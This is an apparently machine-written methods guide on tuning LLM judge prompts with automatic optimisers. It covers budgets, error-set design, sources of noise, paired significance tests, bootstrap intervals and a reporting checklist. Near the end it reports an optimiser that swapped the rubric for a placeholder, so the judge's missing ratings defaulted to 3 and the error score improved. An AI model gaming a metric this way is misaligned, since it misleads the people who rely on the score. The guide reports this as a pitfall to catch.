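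The shop's judge is right 70% of the time, so $\sigma^2$ is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, which gives a sample of 21 replies and five rounds. An accuracy based on 21 replies is very imprecise, but scoring both prompts on the same replies makes the comparison more precise. If a new prompt corrects 13 mistakes per 100 replies and adds none, the standard error of the difference is about 7 points on shared replies and 13 on separate samples.

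Liu and colleagues compared BudgetAPO with five other optimisers on seven tasks and five models, running each combination three times. The other optimisers were OPRO, GEPA, MIPROv2, GrIPS (which edits phrases in the prompt) and aPSF (which divides the prompt into components and updates one at a time). The comparison did not include APO or TextGrad. The tasks covered questions that require several facts, science questions, following instructions and writing code, but none involved judging. The starting prompt was always "You are a helpful assistant."

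| Optimiser | Average score after 250 calls | Runs that returned the starting prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0 | |
| BudgetAPO | 63.5 | 13% |
| OPRO | 61.5 | 24% |
| aPSF | 61.2 | 0% |
| MIPROv2 | 61.0 | 0% |
| GEPA | 59.9 | 86% |
| GrIPS | 59.8 | 16% |

BudgetAPO had the highest average with every model, beating the best baseline by 1.0 to 2.7 points, and its lead over each baseline was statistically significant. No baseline was consistently second best across the models.

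GEPA's poor result is weak evidence about its quality as an optimiser. On five of the seven tasks, its validation set had 300 examples, so it could not finish scoring even the starting prompt within 250 calls. With one model, Gemma 4 31B, it returned the starting prompt in 15 of 21 runs, which matches the number of runs on those five tasks. Anyone limited to 250 calls would give GEPA a smaller validation set.

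The limit counted only calls to the model answering the questions, not calls to the optimiser model. This would favour TextGrad, which makes many optimiser-model calls for each new prompt.

BudgetAPO's lead also depends heavily on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents. This is clearest when Liu and colleagues changed the optimiser model, using Gemma to answer and one run per task:

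| Optimiser model | BudgetAPO | OPRO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 71.2 | 67.0 | 66.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 70.6 | 67.8 | 66.6 |

The ranking is the same with both models, but BudgetAPO led OPRO by about 20 points on HotpotQA. Without that dataset, BudgetAPO's average lead would be 1.7 points with GLM-5, and OPRO would be 0.2 points ahead with Qwen.

### Plotting score against cost

A single final score can hide how much a ranking depends on the budget. Liu and colleagues also ran the optimisers with limits from 100 to 500 calls, using GPT-OSS-20B to answer:

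| Optimiser | 100 calls | 250 calls | 350 calls | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BudgetAPO | 64.9 | 65.2 | 66.4 | 65.2 |
| aPSF | 65.0 | 62.4 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| MIPROv2 | 62.9 | 63.8 | 63.8 | 64.9 |
| OPRO | 61.2 | 63.2 | 62.6 | 63.3 |
| GEPA | 59.2 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 65.1 |

At 250 calls, BudgetAPO is five points ahead of GEPA, but at 500 they are practically equal, so a study's conclusion about GEPA would depend heavily on which of these budgets it tested. The curves also suggest when to stop, since BudgetAPO gained nothing lasting from the extra calls and aPSF scored the same with 500 calls as with 100.

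For OPRO, APO and TextGrad, one long run can show how test scores change with budget. After each round, the program records the prompt the optimiser would return and the calls and money spent so far. When all the runs are over, the team scores the recorded prompts on the test set and plots the results, without using the test scores to pick a stopping point. Optimisers that adjust their settings to the budget need a separate run for each limit. For example, aPSF scores each prompt on 25 examples when the limit is 250 calls but on only 10 when it is 100.

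A team also has to decide how to divide its total budget between rounds. Pryzant and colleagues compared their six-round search with a version that used the same number of calls to generate all its candidates in one step. The single-step version scored lower on F1, by 0.05 on jailbreaks, 0.04 on false statements and 0.01 on sarcasm. Building on earlier candidates therefore helped, but the last few rounds may have been wasted, since scores peaked after about three rounds. If validation scores stop rising that early on a judging task, the remaining calls are better used to score the candidates more precisely or to run the search again.

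### How many errors to include

Researchers often change an error set's size, composition and replacement schedule at the same time, which makes it hard to tell which one affected the results.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the error set for BLPO, their own method, on two of their four image datasets. Results improved as the set grew, were generally best with 10 to 15 errors and then declined slightly. A larger set gives the optimiser model a greater variety of mistakes. It also makes the candidates' scores more reliable, because BLPO scores them on the same set. These results don't show how much each benefit contributed.

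The limit of ten was therefore close to ideal for BLPO. It was probably too high for their version of APO, which used the original images, because GPT-o3 wrote worse prompts as it received more images. Text takes up less of the model's input than images, so a text judge may benefit from larger error sets. However, ten long essays or conversations could cause a similar problem.

It also matters whether a study counts errors or examples. TextGrad's batch of ten contains about three errors when the judge is right 70% of the time and one when it is right 90% of the time. To collect $r$ errors from a judge with accuracy $a$, the program has to judge about

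$$\frac{r}{1-a}$$

examples. Ten errors take about 33 examples at 70% accuracy and 100 at 90%. A fixed number of errors therefore becomes more expensive as the judge improves, and it may eventually require more labelled examples than the team has.

APO and TextGrad draw new examples in every round, while BudgetAPO uses the same sample for the whole run and always takes the first failures in the list. If neither new prompt is accepted, the next request contains the same prompt and the same errors, so only randomness in the optimiser model's output can produce a different rewrite. However, a fixed sample makes the scores of successive prompts comparable.

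Liu and colleagues tested a version of BudgetAPO that drew a new sample in each round and rescored the current prompt on it. Average accuracy with Gemma fell from 71.6% to 70.2%. Almost all of this drop came from HotpotQA, and the average on the other six tasks changed by only 0.1 points. The test changed the error set and the scoring sample together. A judge-tuning program can separate the two by scoring every prompt on the same validation examples but drawing new training errors for each request.

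### Which errors to include

The shop's judge makes two kinds of mistake, wrong passes and wrong fails. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 can make 20 kinds, since it can give any of four wrong scores for each of the five correct ones. A random set of ten errors might include eight kinds, and the optimiser model might respond with a vague rule to cover them all. *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading* calls this rule dilution and describes a method, CARO (March 2026), that avoids it by handling each kind of error separately.

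CARO grades a batch of answers and counts how often the grader confuses each pair of scores. It takes the four most common kinds of error, such as giving a 1 to answers that deserve a 0. For each kind, the optimiser model receives:

- examples of that error, with the grader's explanations
- correctly graded answers with either of the two scores, chosen because the grader was unsure about them
- the counts of all the other errors

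The optimiser model diagnoses the confusion and checks whether its proposed fix might cause other errors. A second request turns the diagnosis into rules. CARO then creates several candidate prompts. Most add the rules for one kind of error, while others add a combined set. It keeps four prompts for the next round, giving a bonus to candidates that address different kinds of error.

The correctly graded answers are essential, because separating the errors without them would make one-sided rules like candidate C's more likely.

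The experiments compared CARO with GradeOpt, which mixes different kinds of error in one update. GPT-4o mini was both the grader and the optimiser model, and the figures are averages of three runs:

| Answers to grade | Accuracy: expert rubric | Accuracy: GradeOpt | Accuracy: CARO | Kappa: GradeOpt | Kappa: CARO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths teachers, 8 tasks | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
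| School physics, 11 criteria | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Elementary science, 5 tasks | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.59 |

Kappa is more reliable than accuracy here because some of the physics criteria have very uneven labels. On one of them, CARO raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.90 while kappa went from 0.01 to −0.02, so the grader was probably just giving the common label more often. Kappa still improved on all eight teacher tasks, all five elementary tasks and 10 of the 11 physics criteria.

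CARO was also cheaper, at an estimated \$2 compared with \$5 for GradeOpt. Both methods ran for six rounds, but CARO made about 8,000 calls per task and GradeOpt about 40,000. The difference in cost was proportionally smaller than the difference in calls because CARO's calls were about twice as expensive on average.

These results do not prove that mixing errors was GradeOpt's main weakness, because CARO also added correct examples, a different way of choosing candidates and explicit checks for side effects. CARO's final selections are more direct evidence, with rules for a single kind of error chosen 93% of the time and combined rules 7%. But with four kinds of error, each prompt produces four single-error candidates and one combined candidate, so a random choice would pick a single-error candidate 80% of the time.

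Failure counts alone are a poor substitute for failed examples. When Liu and colleagues replaced one of BudgetAPO's three failed examples with a count of failures, average accuracy over nine runs fell by 8.8 points. Most of that drop came from HotpotQA, but accuracy also fell by 2.3 and 3.5 points on the two instruction-following tasks.

### Which examples to label

CARO can sort errors by type only if human labels already exist. In *Enhancing LLM-as-a-Judge through Active-Sampling-based Prompt Optimization*, Zhen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) started with no labels and had the program choose which examples people should label next. They developed the method at Samsung, where judging replies from a health-coaching chatbot required experts.

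In each round, the program looks for examples about which the judge is uncertain. It runs the judge at four temperatures and on five paraphrases of the example, then adds the variances of the two sets of scores. It also groups the examples by topic and favours a selection that covers all the groups. Experts label the selected examples, and the optimiser model compares all the labels so far with the judge's scores and rewrites the prompt. (The paper's printed algorithm fills in the uncertainty scores at random, which contradicts the text. An implementation should use the variances.)

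Zhen and colleagues tested active sampling on the health-coaching replies and on news summaries, both of which had human quality scores. They compared it with random selection and with a method that picks examples representative of the whole dataset. Active sampling greatly reduced the judge's mean squared error after five rounds, when experts had labelled 16% of the training examples. The other two methods needed 32% to 50% of the examples labelled to do as well. Active sampling's advantage shrank as the number of labels grew, and in some experiments all three methods got worse in later rounds.

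Saving labels requires many more judge calls. With 1,000 unlabelled examples and nine calls per example, the first round takes about 9,000 calls, and each later round takes slightly fewer as the unlabelled pool shrinks. At the invented prices above, five rounds would cost at most \$4.50, while labelling 160 examples instead of 320 would save \$80. Comparing methods under a fixed limit on judge calls would make this one look wasteful, even though it could greatly reduce the total cost.

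The team needs a separate random sample for validation and testing, not the selected examples. The program chose those examples because the judge was uncertain about them, so the judge's agreement with human labels may be much lower on them than on typical examples.

### Can fewer examples produce a better prompt?

Fewer examples can make a good prompt easier to find. *p1* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) optimised prompts for competition maths problems and found no improvement with all 30 training problems. With only two, accuracy on the following year's problems rose from 47.0% to 54.0%.

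They explain this by dividing the variation in prompts' scores into two parts. Suppose $N$ prompts each answer $K$ questions $M$ times, and prompt $i$ has probability $p_{ij}$ of answering question $j$ correctly. Let $\bar p_i$ be that prompt's average over the questions, and $\bar p$ the average over all the prompts. The expected variance of the prompts' measured scores is then

$$\underbrace{\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\frac{p_{ij}(1-p_{ij})}{KM}}_{\text{random variation in the answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\bar p_i-\bar p)^2}_{\text{real differences between prompts}}$$

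An optimiser can learn only from the real differences between prompts' scores. Adding questions reduces the random variation in those scores, but can also reduce the real differences if different questions favour different prompts. Gao and colleagues therefore kept the two questions on which 16 candidate prompts differed most.

The method is less useful for tuning a judge than this result suggests. Its gains came from reinforcement learning, which trained the weights of the model that wrote the prompts. When GEPA used the same two problems for training or validation, it did not improve on the starting prompt. On an instruction-following task where a good prompt tended to help with most questions, training on four questions raised accuracy only from 35.0% to 35.7%, while training on all 64 raised it to 39.5%. Even in maths, training on a single problem either helped very little or made the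 prompt worse.

Choosing the examples can also take a lot of compute. To measure the variances in the maths problems, Gao and colleagues generated 128 answers to each of the 30 problems with each of the 16 prompts, or 61,440 answers in total.

Two judge prompts may have similar average scores because they are about equally accurate overall. Suppose a strict prompt is right on 90% of polite replies and 50% of terse ones, while a lenient prompt is right on 50% of polite replies and 90% of terse ones. If both kinds of reply are equally common, both prompts have an accuracy of 70%. Testing them only on terse replies would make the lenient prompt look much better, though it is no better overall. Examples on which prompts disagree can be useful in an error set, but the examples used to choose between prompts should have the same mix of replies as the judge's real work.

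### Tuning the settings for each optimiser

The three optimisers use examples in different ways, so a fair comparison does not need identical error sets. OPRO's examples only illustrate the task, so adding more may do little, and the number of examples used for scoring matters more. For APO, the key choice is how many errors to put in each group. Small groups can lead to narrow rules, while larger groups produce fewer separate criticisms because there are fewer of them. TextGrad adds two optimiser-model calls for each example in a batch, and a large batch can fill the rewriting request with conflicting comments.

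Tuning only one optimiser can give it a lead. Liu and colleagues tried other values for the target standard error that sets BudgetAPO's sample size. With Gemma, the default of 0.10 scored 71.6%, and the alternatives scored between 69.2% and 70.3%. These differences of 1.3 to 2.4 points are about as large as BudgetAPO's lead over the best baseline with most models. Liu and colleagues ran the official implementations of the baselines, most of which were designed for much larger budgets.

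The simplest solution is to give each optimiser the same total budget and let it spend part of that on short trial runs. With 4,000 judge calls per optimiser, the shop could try these settings:

| Optimiser | Setting | Values to try | Length of each trial | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPRO | Examples used to score a prompt | 25, 50 | 1 round | 600 |
| APO | Errors in each group | 2, 4, 8 | 1 round | 480 |
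| TextGrad | Examples in each batch | 3, 10, 20 | 3 rounds | 549 |

The APO figure assumes 12 examples per candidate. Scoring the best prompt from each trial on the same 50 validation examples adds at most 150 calls, so every optimiser has at least 3,300 left for its main run. That run should start again from the original prompt, because continuing from the best trial would favour optimisers with more trials.

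Such short trials can identify only settings that work very badly. On 50 examples, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a small lead for one setting could easily be due to chance. The shop should keep the published setting unless another is clearly better, and report every setting it tried and what each cost.

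## Testing whether one optimiser beat another

Suppose two optimisers get equal budgets, and one produces a judge prompt that scores three points higher on the test set than the other's. The higher score could mean that the first prompt is really better, or also that the first optimiser is better and would win again on a repeat of both runs. The claim about the optimisers needs more evidence, because an optimiser can produce a very different prompt each time it runs.

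### Four sources of noise

A repeat of the comparison could give another result for four reasons:

| Source | What changes in a repeat | What reduces the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The team draws other items | More test items |
| Optimiser | Random choices lead to another prompt | More optimisation runs |
| Judge | The same prompt and item produce another verdict | More judge calls per item |
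| Human labels | Other raters give other labels | More raters per item |

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the noise from drawing the items "data noise" and the noise from repeated answers "prediction noise". Let $A(x,\epsilon)$ be 1 if the judge is right about item $x$ on call $\epsilon$, and 0 if it is wrong. The total variance is then the sum of the two:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{x,\epsilon}[A] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\big[\mathrm{E}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{data noise}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_\epsilon[A]\big]}_{\text{prediction noise}}$$

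A comparison of optimisers adds the variation between optimisation runs. With $n$ test items, $R$ runs of each optimiser and $K$ judge calls per item, the variance of the measured gap is roughly

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{R} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{calls}}}{nRK}$$

if one ignores interactions, such as a run that happens to suit certain items. The first term does not contain $R$, so repeating the runs on the same test set cannot reduce it. Nor can the spread of the repeated scores reveal it, because a set of items that happens to favour one optimiser will do so in every run.

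Many papers print that spread after a ± sign. *SEPO* (2026) defines the number after the ± as the standard deviation over three optimisation runs, all tested on the same examples at temperature 0. In a result such as 62.0 ± 2.6, the 2.6 measures how much accuracy varied between runs. It doesn't measure how much accuracy would vary on other test examples.

The image study by Pan and colleagues shows how misleading this can be. With Maverick as the judge of unsafe images, OPRO had an accuracy of 0.76 and TextGrad 0.73, each ±0.01, which looks like a clear win for OPRO. But the test set had 110 images, so the gap is about three images. The standard error of OPRO's accuracy is

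$$\sqrt{\frac{0.76 \times 0.24}{110}} \approx 0.041$$

and TextGrad's is 0.042. Since every call used a temperature of 0, a small spread between repeats is unsurprising.

### How much judges and optimisers vary

Some judges vary a lot between identical runs. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, needed a judge for short comments that a language model had written about training documents. Six reviewers wrote 120 reviews of 83 comments. The team and an AI agent then revised the judge prompt about 50 times, and kappa rose from 0.37 to 0.55. But rerunning the same prompt could change kappa by about 0.13, over two thirds of the gain, so the team tested one change at a time and ignored small movements.

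Sampling adds further uncertainty. With 83 comments, 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.55, the standard error of kappa is about 0.10. The overall improvement is plausible, but the scores are too noisy to show which of two successive revisions was better. The reviewers also added and discussed reviews during the tuning, so the team treats the kappa figures as illustrative.

Other judges are much steadier. When Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) reran their judge in *MA-Bench*, a benchmark of military planning, kappa changed by only 0.004. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, agreement between three runs of the same judge, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, ranged from 0.76 for GPT-5 to 0.92 for Claude Opus 4.7. A team can measure how steady its own judge is by running the starting prompt on the same items several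 times. If the verdicts change often, averaging several calls per item will help.

Optimisers can vary even more. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, tested TextGrad, GEPA and their own optimiser on judges for LinkedIn's hiring assistant. Their optimiser, also called SPEAR, writes Python code to analyse the judge's errors. On a judge of job locations, the average kappa over seven runs was 0.483 for SPEAR, 0.260 for GEPA and 0.159 for TextGrad. In another comparison with just one run each, SPEAR scored 0.254 and GEPA 0.218, so the same study with single runs would have found almost no difference between them. (TextGrad had a weaker optimiser model in the seven-run comparison, so its low score there is not a fair result.)

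Lu and colleagues report a p-value below 0.001 for SPEAR's lead over GEPA across three judges. Their test accounts for random variation between runs, but not for variation from the choice of examples. Each judge had only about 130 examples, and a single kappa had a 95% interval of about ±0.17. The result is therefore strong evidence that SPEAR would beat GEPA again on the same examples, but weaker evidence that it would do so on new ones.

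In *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026), by contrast, the scores of MIPROv2 and SIMBA varied by less than 2% across three runs in most settings. A team cannot know in advance how much its scores will vary between runs, so it needs at least a few runs per optimiser. Even five may be too few, as in the validated comparisons of Melcer and colleagues.

### A paired test for two prompts

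The OPRO and TextGrad judges judged the same images, which allows a more precise comparison than separate sets would. With separate sets, the two standard errors of about 0.04 would combine to 0.059. Images that both judges get right, or both get wrong, do not help show which judge is better.

Suppose that only OPRO's judge is right on 12 of the 110 images and only TextGrad's is right on 9 (both counts are invented). If the two prompts were equally good, each of these 21 images would be as likely to favour one as the other, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 9, in either direction, is

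$$p = 2\sum_{i=12}^{21}\binom{21}{i}\frac{1}{2^{21}} \approx 0.66$$

This is the exact McNemar test. Equally good prompts would produce a gap at least this large about two thirds of the time, so the result is no evidence that OPRO's prompt is better. With 21 images on which the judges disagree, the split would have to be at least 16 to 5 for $p$ to fall below 0.05. A gap of three images could never be significant, because $p$ would be 0.25 even if the judges disagreed on only three images and OPRO's judge was right about all of them.

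An interval is more informative than a p-value alone. Let $q$ be the share of items on which only one judge is right, and $\Delta$ the gap in accuracy. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, use the fact that the gap then has a variance of $q - \Delta^2$ per item, so its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\Delta) = \sqrt{\frac{q-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

For the invented counts, $q$ is 0.19 and the standard error is 0.042. The 95% interval for OPRO's lead runs from about −5 to +11 points.

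The McNemar test needs verdicts that are either right or wrong. For ratings, a team can calculate how much closer one judge is than the other to the human score on each item, then apply a paired permutation test to those differences. Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026) did this in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, randomly flipping the signs of the item differences 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of these random versions with a total difference at least as large as the real one.

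### How many test items a comparison needs

The same variance gives the number of items needed to detect a gap:

$$n \approx (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{q-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size $\Delta$. For a 5-point gap between prompts that differ in correctness on 20% of items, $n$ is 7.84 × 0.1975/0.0025, or about 620. The table gives approximate values of $n$ for other assumptions.

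| Items on which only one judge is right | 3-point gap | 5-point gap | 8-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 860 | 310 | 110 |
| 20% | 1,730 | 620 | 240 |
| 30% | 2,610 | 930 | 360 |

In Hu and Tang's experiments, rewriting an instruction gave a variance of about 0.03 to 0.2 per item, so 0.2 is a cautious assumption for two versions of one prompt. If both versions were tested on the same 110 items, the gap between them would have to be about 12 percentage points to have an 80% chance of being detected. If each prompt had its own test set, detecting a rise from 75% to 80% would take about 1,090 items per prompt.

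These numbers apply to two fixed prompts. Comparing optimisers also requires repeated runs of each, because a test set of any size can only show which of two particular prompts is better.

Errors in the human labels make the problem harder. Suppose a share $e$ of the pass-or-fail labels is wrong at random. A judge with a true accuracy of $a$ will then have a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e = e + (1-2e)\,a$$

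so every gap shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a real 5-point gap looks like 4 points, and the number of items needed rises from 620 to about 970. If the raters share a bias, more items will not help, since the comparison will favour whichever prompt reproduces that bias.

The drug-discovery judge was tuned on 20 questions and tested on only 10. It gives four scores per question, and a score one step away from the human one counts as half right. Its rise in alignment from 0.80 to 0.86 is therefore equal to moving five of the 40 scores one step closer to the human scores. If each of the five were in a different question and nothing else changed, an exact test on the questions would give a p-value of 0.06. If several were in the same question, the evidence would be weaker still.

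### Intervals for kappa and macro-F1

Kappa and macro-F1 are not averages of separate item scores, so the paired formulas above do not apply to them. A bootstrap estimates their uncertainty by repeatedly drawing a new test set from the existing one:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    sample = n test items, drawn at random with replacement
    a = kappa between judge A and the human labels on sample
    b = kappa between judge B and the human labels on sample
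    record a - b
interval = 2.5th to 97.5th percentile of the recorded differences
```

Both judges need the same sample each time to keep the comparison paired. Using macro-F1 instead only requires changing the two lines that calculate kappa. If the judge scores several aspects of one conversation, the program should draw whole conversations, because verdicts on the same text tend to be right or wrong together. To compare optimisers instead of two fixed prompts, the program should also draw from each optimiser's runs with replacement, although three runs give only a rough estimate.

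The intervals are often wide. The shop's judge has a kappa of 0.34 on 100 replies, with a 95% interval of about 0.15 to 0.52. Rare classes are a particular problem because some resamples may contain almost none of their items. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (Marchenko and Somov, 2026), a study of prompts for detecting toxic comments, avoided this by resampling separately within each combination of group and label. But if the test set contains only five examples of a class, no resampling method can show how the judge would do on other examples of it.

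### Picking the best of many prompts

The best of many validation scores is partly due to luck. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) emphasises that this is true even though the language model never trains on the labels.

If $k$ candidates are all exactly as good as the starting prompt, the best one will still appear better by about

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}\,m_k$$

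where $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal variables (1.03 for 4 candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.16 for 40). The constant $\sigma^2$ is the variance per item that is specific to each candidate. It is smaller than $q-\Delta^2$ because luck in the starting prompt's score affects all the comparisons equally. Hu and Tang found that about half of the variance was specific to each candidate.

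For the shop, suppose OPRO tests 40 prompts on 100 replies, and each prompt is right where the original is wrong, or wrong where the original is right, on 20% of them. Half of 0.20 is 0.10, so even if none of the 40 was an improvement, the best prompt would appear better by about $\sqrt{0.10/100} \times 2.16 = 0.068$, or 7 points.

Giummarra and colleagues simulated this effect for GEPA and SkillOpt, an optimiser that edits a document of instructions added to the prompt. They took the selected prompt's item-by-item differences from the starting prompt, removed the average gain, flipped signs at random and kept the best of $k$ simulated candidates. The table shows the results for DeepSeek V4 Flash, in points:

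| Optimiser and task | Candidates | Validation examples | Validation gain | Median gain by chance | Test gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, HotpotQA | 9 | 100 | 1.3 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| SkillOpt, HotpotQA | 20 | 100 | 0.8 | 5.9 | −6.2 |
| SkillOpt, maths | 20 | 50 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.4 |
| GEPA, maths | 3 | 100 | 6.0 | 1.9 | 4.4 |

Only one validation gain was larger than chance would usually produce, and it was also the only one that clearly carried over to the test set. But the simulation can't replace a test set. With another model, SkillOpt's validation score on HotpotQA rose by 15.6 points, but its test score fell by 3.2.

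The bias is severe with small validation sets. Hu and Tang compared GEPA's validation scores with its scores on 600 held-out items. With 16 validation items, the default in Microsoft's version of APO, GEPA appeared to gain 18.8 points at sorting banking queries, but the real gain was 1.2. When GEPA started from its own best prompt, it appeared to gain 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1. With 256 validation items, the apparent gains from that start were under 4 points, much closer to the real ones.

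Scoring prompts on the same examples used to choose them can also reverse a ranking. Lu and colleagues computed their seven-run scores on the validation examples. When they reserved half of those examples for testing, SPEAR's kappa on a judge of employment types was 0.820 on the half used for choosing prompts and 0.377 on the test half, where GEPA scored 0.691.

The McNemar test is valid for prompts fixed in advance and tested on fresh items, so it should be used on the test set. Hu and Tang also tried requiring a significant result before their search accepted a rewrite. This lowered held-out accuracy on a question-classification task by 7 points with one model and 12 with another, because the search rejected too many useful changes. A simpler precaution, scoring the starting and final prompts on 64 fresh items, removed the bias on average, but individual estimates of the gain were still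 typically wrong by about 6 points.

### Making several comparisons

Three optimisers give three pairs to compare. With three judges and four datasets, as in the image study, there are 36 comparisons, and a 5% threshold would produce about two false positives even if all the optimisers were equally good.

Holm's procedure corrects for making several comparisons. It orders the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with $0.05/m$, the second with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose the p-values are 0.012 for OPRO against APO, 0.030 for OPRO against TextGrad and 0.20 for APO against TextGrad. The first is below 0.05/3 = 0.017, so it is significant. The second is above 0.05/2 = 0.025, so the procedure stops and the other two comparisons are not significant. Choosing one main comparison before the experiment avoids much of the loss of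 power caused by this correction.

A different correction suits a paper that reports only its best prompt. Marchenko and Somov compared 36 prompts, including some from APO and GEPA, with a starting prompt for detecting toxic comments. They scored each prompt on whichever of eight identity groups it handled worst. The best prompt beat the starting prompt by 1.9 points. To estimate how large the best gain would be by chance alone, they drew 4,000 bootstrap samples, subtracted each prompt's observed gain so that its average became zero, and recorded the largest remaining gain in each sample. These largest gains averaged 2.7 points, more than the best prompt's 1.9.

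Their test set had over 3,500 comments, but the worst-group score is calculated from only a small part of them. Across their three datasets, the best prompt's gain from chance alone was about three times as large on the worst-group score as on balanced accuracy over the whole test set. A team that reports its judge's score on the worst category should therefore expect much more noise in it than in the overall score.

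### Human agreement as a yardstick

A kappa of 0.54 may be close to what a human expert would achieve. In *MA-Bench*, four qualified military planners graded the same 190 pass-or-fail items. The average kappa between pairs of planners was 0.43, and the judge's kappa with the planners' majority vote was 0.54.

This doesn't show that the judge was better than the planners. A majority vote cancels out some individual errors, so it is easier to agree with than a single person. The 0.54 also excludes 26 items on which the planners split two against two, which were probably among the hardest. The judge's average kappa with each of the four planners was 0.40.

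The most useful comparison measures the judge and a human against the same target. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues left out each planner in turn and compared that planner and the judge with the majority of the other three. The average kappa was 0.52 for the planner left out and 0.46 for the judge. An optimiser would therefore need to raise the judge's kappa by about 0.06 for the judge to match a typical planner. Further gains might reflect these four planners' preferences more than better judgement. The real gap may be slightly larger, because the team had used the same verdicts to choose between two versions of the judge prompt.

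Human agreement can also vary between parts of a task. In the drug-discovery study, agreement among the five annotators was 0.63 on whether an answer was complete but 0.12 to 0.27 on the other three criteria. When the annotators unknowingly scored five questions twice, they repeated their own scores 82% of the time. An optimiser that leads mainly on the criteria with low agreement may just be matching the habits of one group of annotators, so results should be compared with human agreement separately for each criterion.

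### Reporting checklist

- The judge and optimiser model, with exact versions and temperatures, and the full starting and final prompts.
- The size of the training, validation and test sets, how the team drew them, and the number of test items in the rarest class.
- The number of candidate prompts each optimiser scored on the validation set, and its total budget.
- The number of runs per optimiser, with the score of every run and not only the best.
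- Validation and test scores for both the starting prompt and the final prompts.
- For each main comparison, the number of items that only one judge got right, the gap, its 95% interval and the p-value.
- What each ± covers: test items, optimisation runs, repeated judge calls or a combination.
- How much the score changes when the judge repeats the same prompt on the same items.
- Agreement between human raters for each criterion, the result for a held-out rater, and the treatment of ties.
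- Every comparison the team made, including those it left out of the main results, and the correction it used.
- The verdict and human label for every test item, so that others can repeat the tests.

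## Checking an optimised judge prompt before using it

A significant gain on the test set shows that the judge matches human labels more often with the new prompt on examples like those in the set. It doesn't show which verdicts changed or whether the judge still returns a usable verdict every time. A higher-scoring prompt can still make the judge worse overall, so a team should compare the outputs from the old and new prompts before switching.

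### Overfitting to the tuning examples

The usual sign of overfitting is a much higher score on the tuning examples than on new ones. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, tuned a judge that rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully a sentence expressed a set of facts. They revised the prompt repeatedly, without a named optimiser, using DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview as the judge and 540 sentences they had scored themselves. After freezing the prompt, they scored 108 new sentences. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa and the percentage of exact matches with the human scores.

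| Judge | Kappa, 540 tuning items | Kappa, 108 new items | Exact, tuning | Exact, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6 | 70.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7 | 69.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8 | 48.1 |

Only DeepSeek, the judge used for tuning, agreed much less with the human scores on the new sentences. The new sentences weren't harder in general, since the other judges matched the human scores more often on them. Variation between runs is too small to explain the drop, because two further runs of DeepSeek on the tuning items gave kappas of 0.592 and 0.568. Some of the drop could still be chance, because a kappa from 108 items is imprecise. The comparison shows that the tuning score overstated DeepSeek's agreement,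 but it doesn't show that tuning made DeepSeek worse than before, because it covers only the final prompt.

To check an optimised prompt, a team has to score both it and the old prompt on the same held-out items. The team can also watch for overfitting during the run. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes optimisation loops for contract review and code assessment that raise a warning when the training pass rate goes up but the held-out pass rate doesn't. Held-out examples used this way are a validation set, so the final score needs a separate test set.

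### Missing verdicts

An early version of one of Wahi's loops tuned a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the rubric with a placeholder, and the judge wrote prose without any ratings. The program treated every missing rating as a 3. A constant 3 was closer to the human average than the old judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the mean absolute error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the program chose the placeholder prompt.

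A missing verdict should count as an error, and the number of missing verdicts should appear next to the main score. A prompt that generally works can still return no verdict for some inputs. In the toxicity study by Marchenko and Somov, one prompt from an evolutionary optimiser produced no label for 79 English comments, 16% of the English test set.

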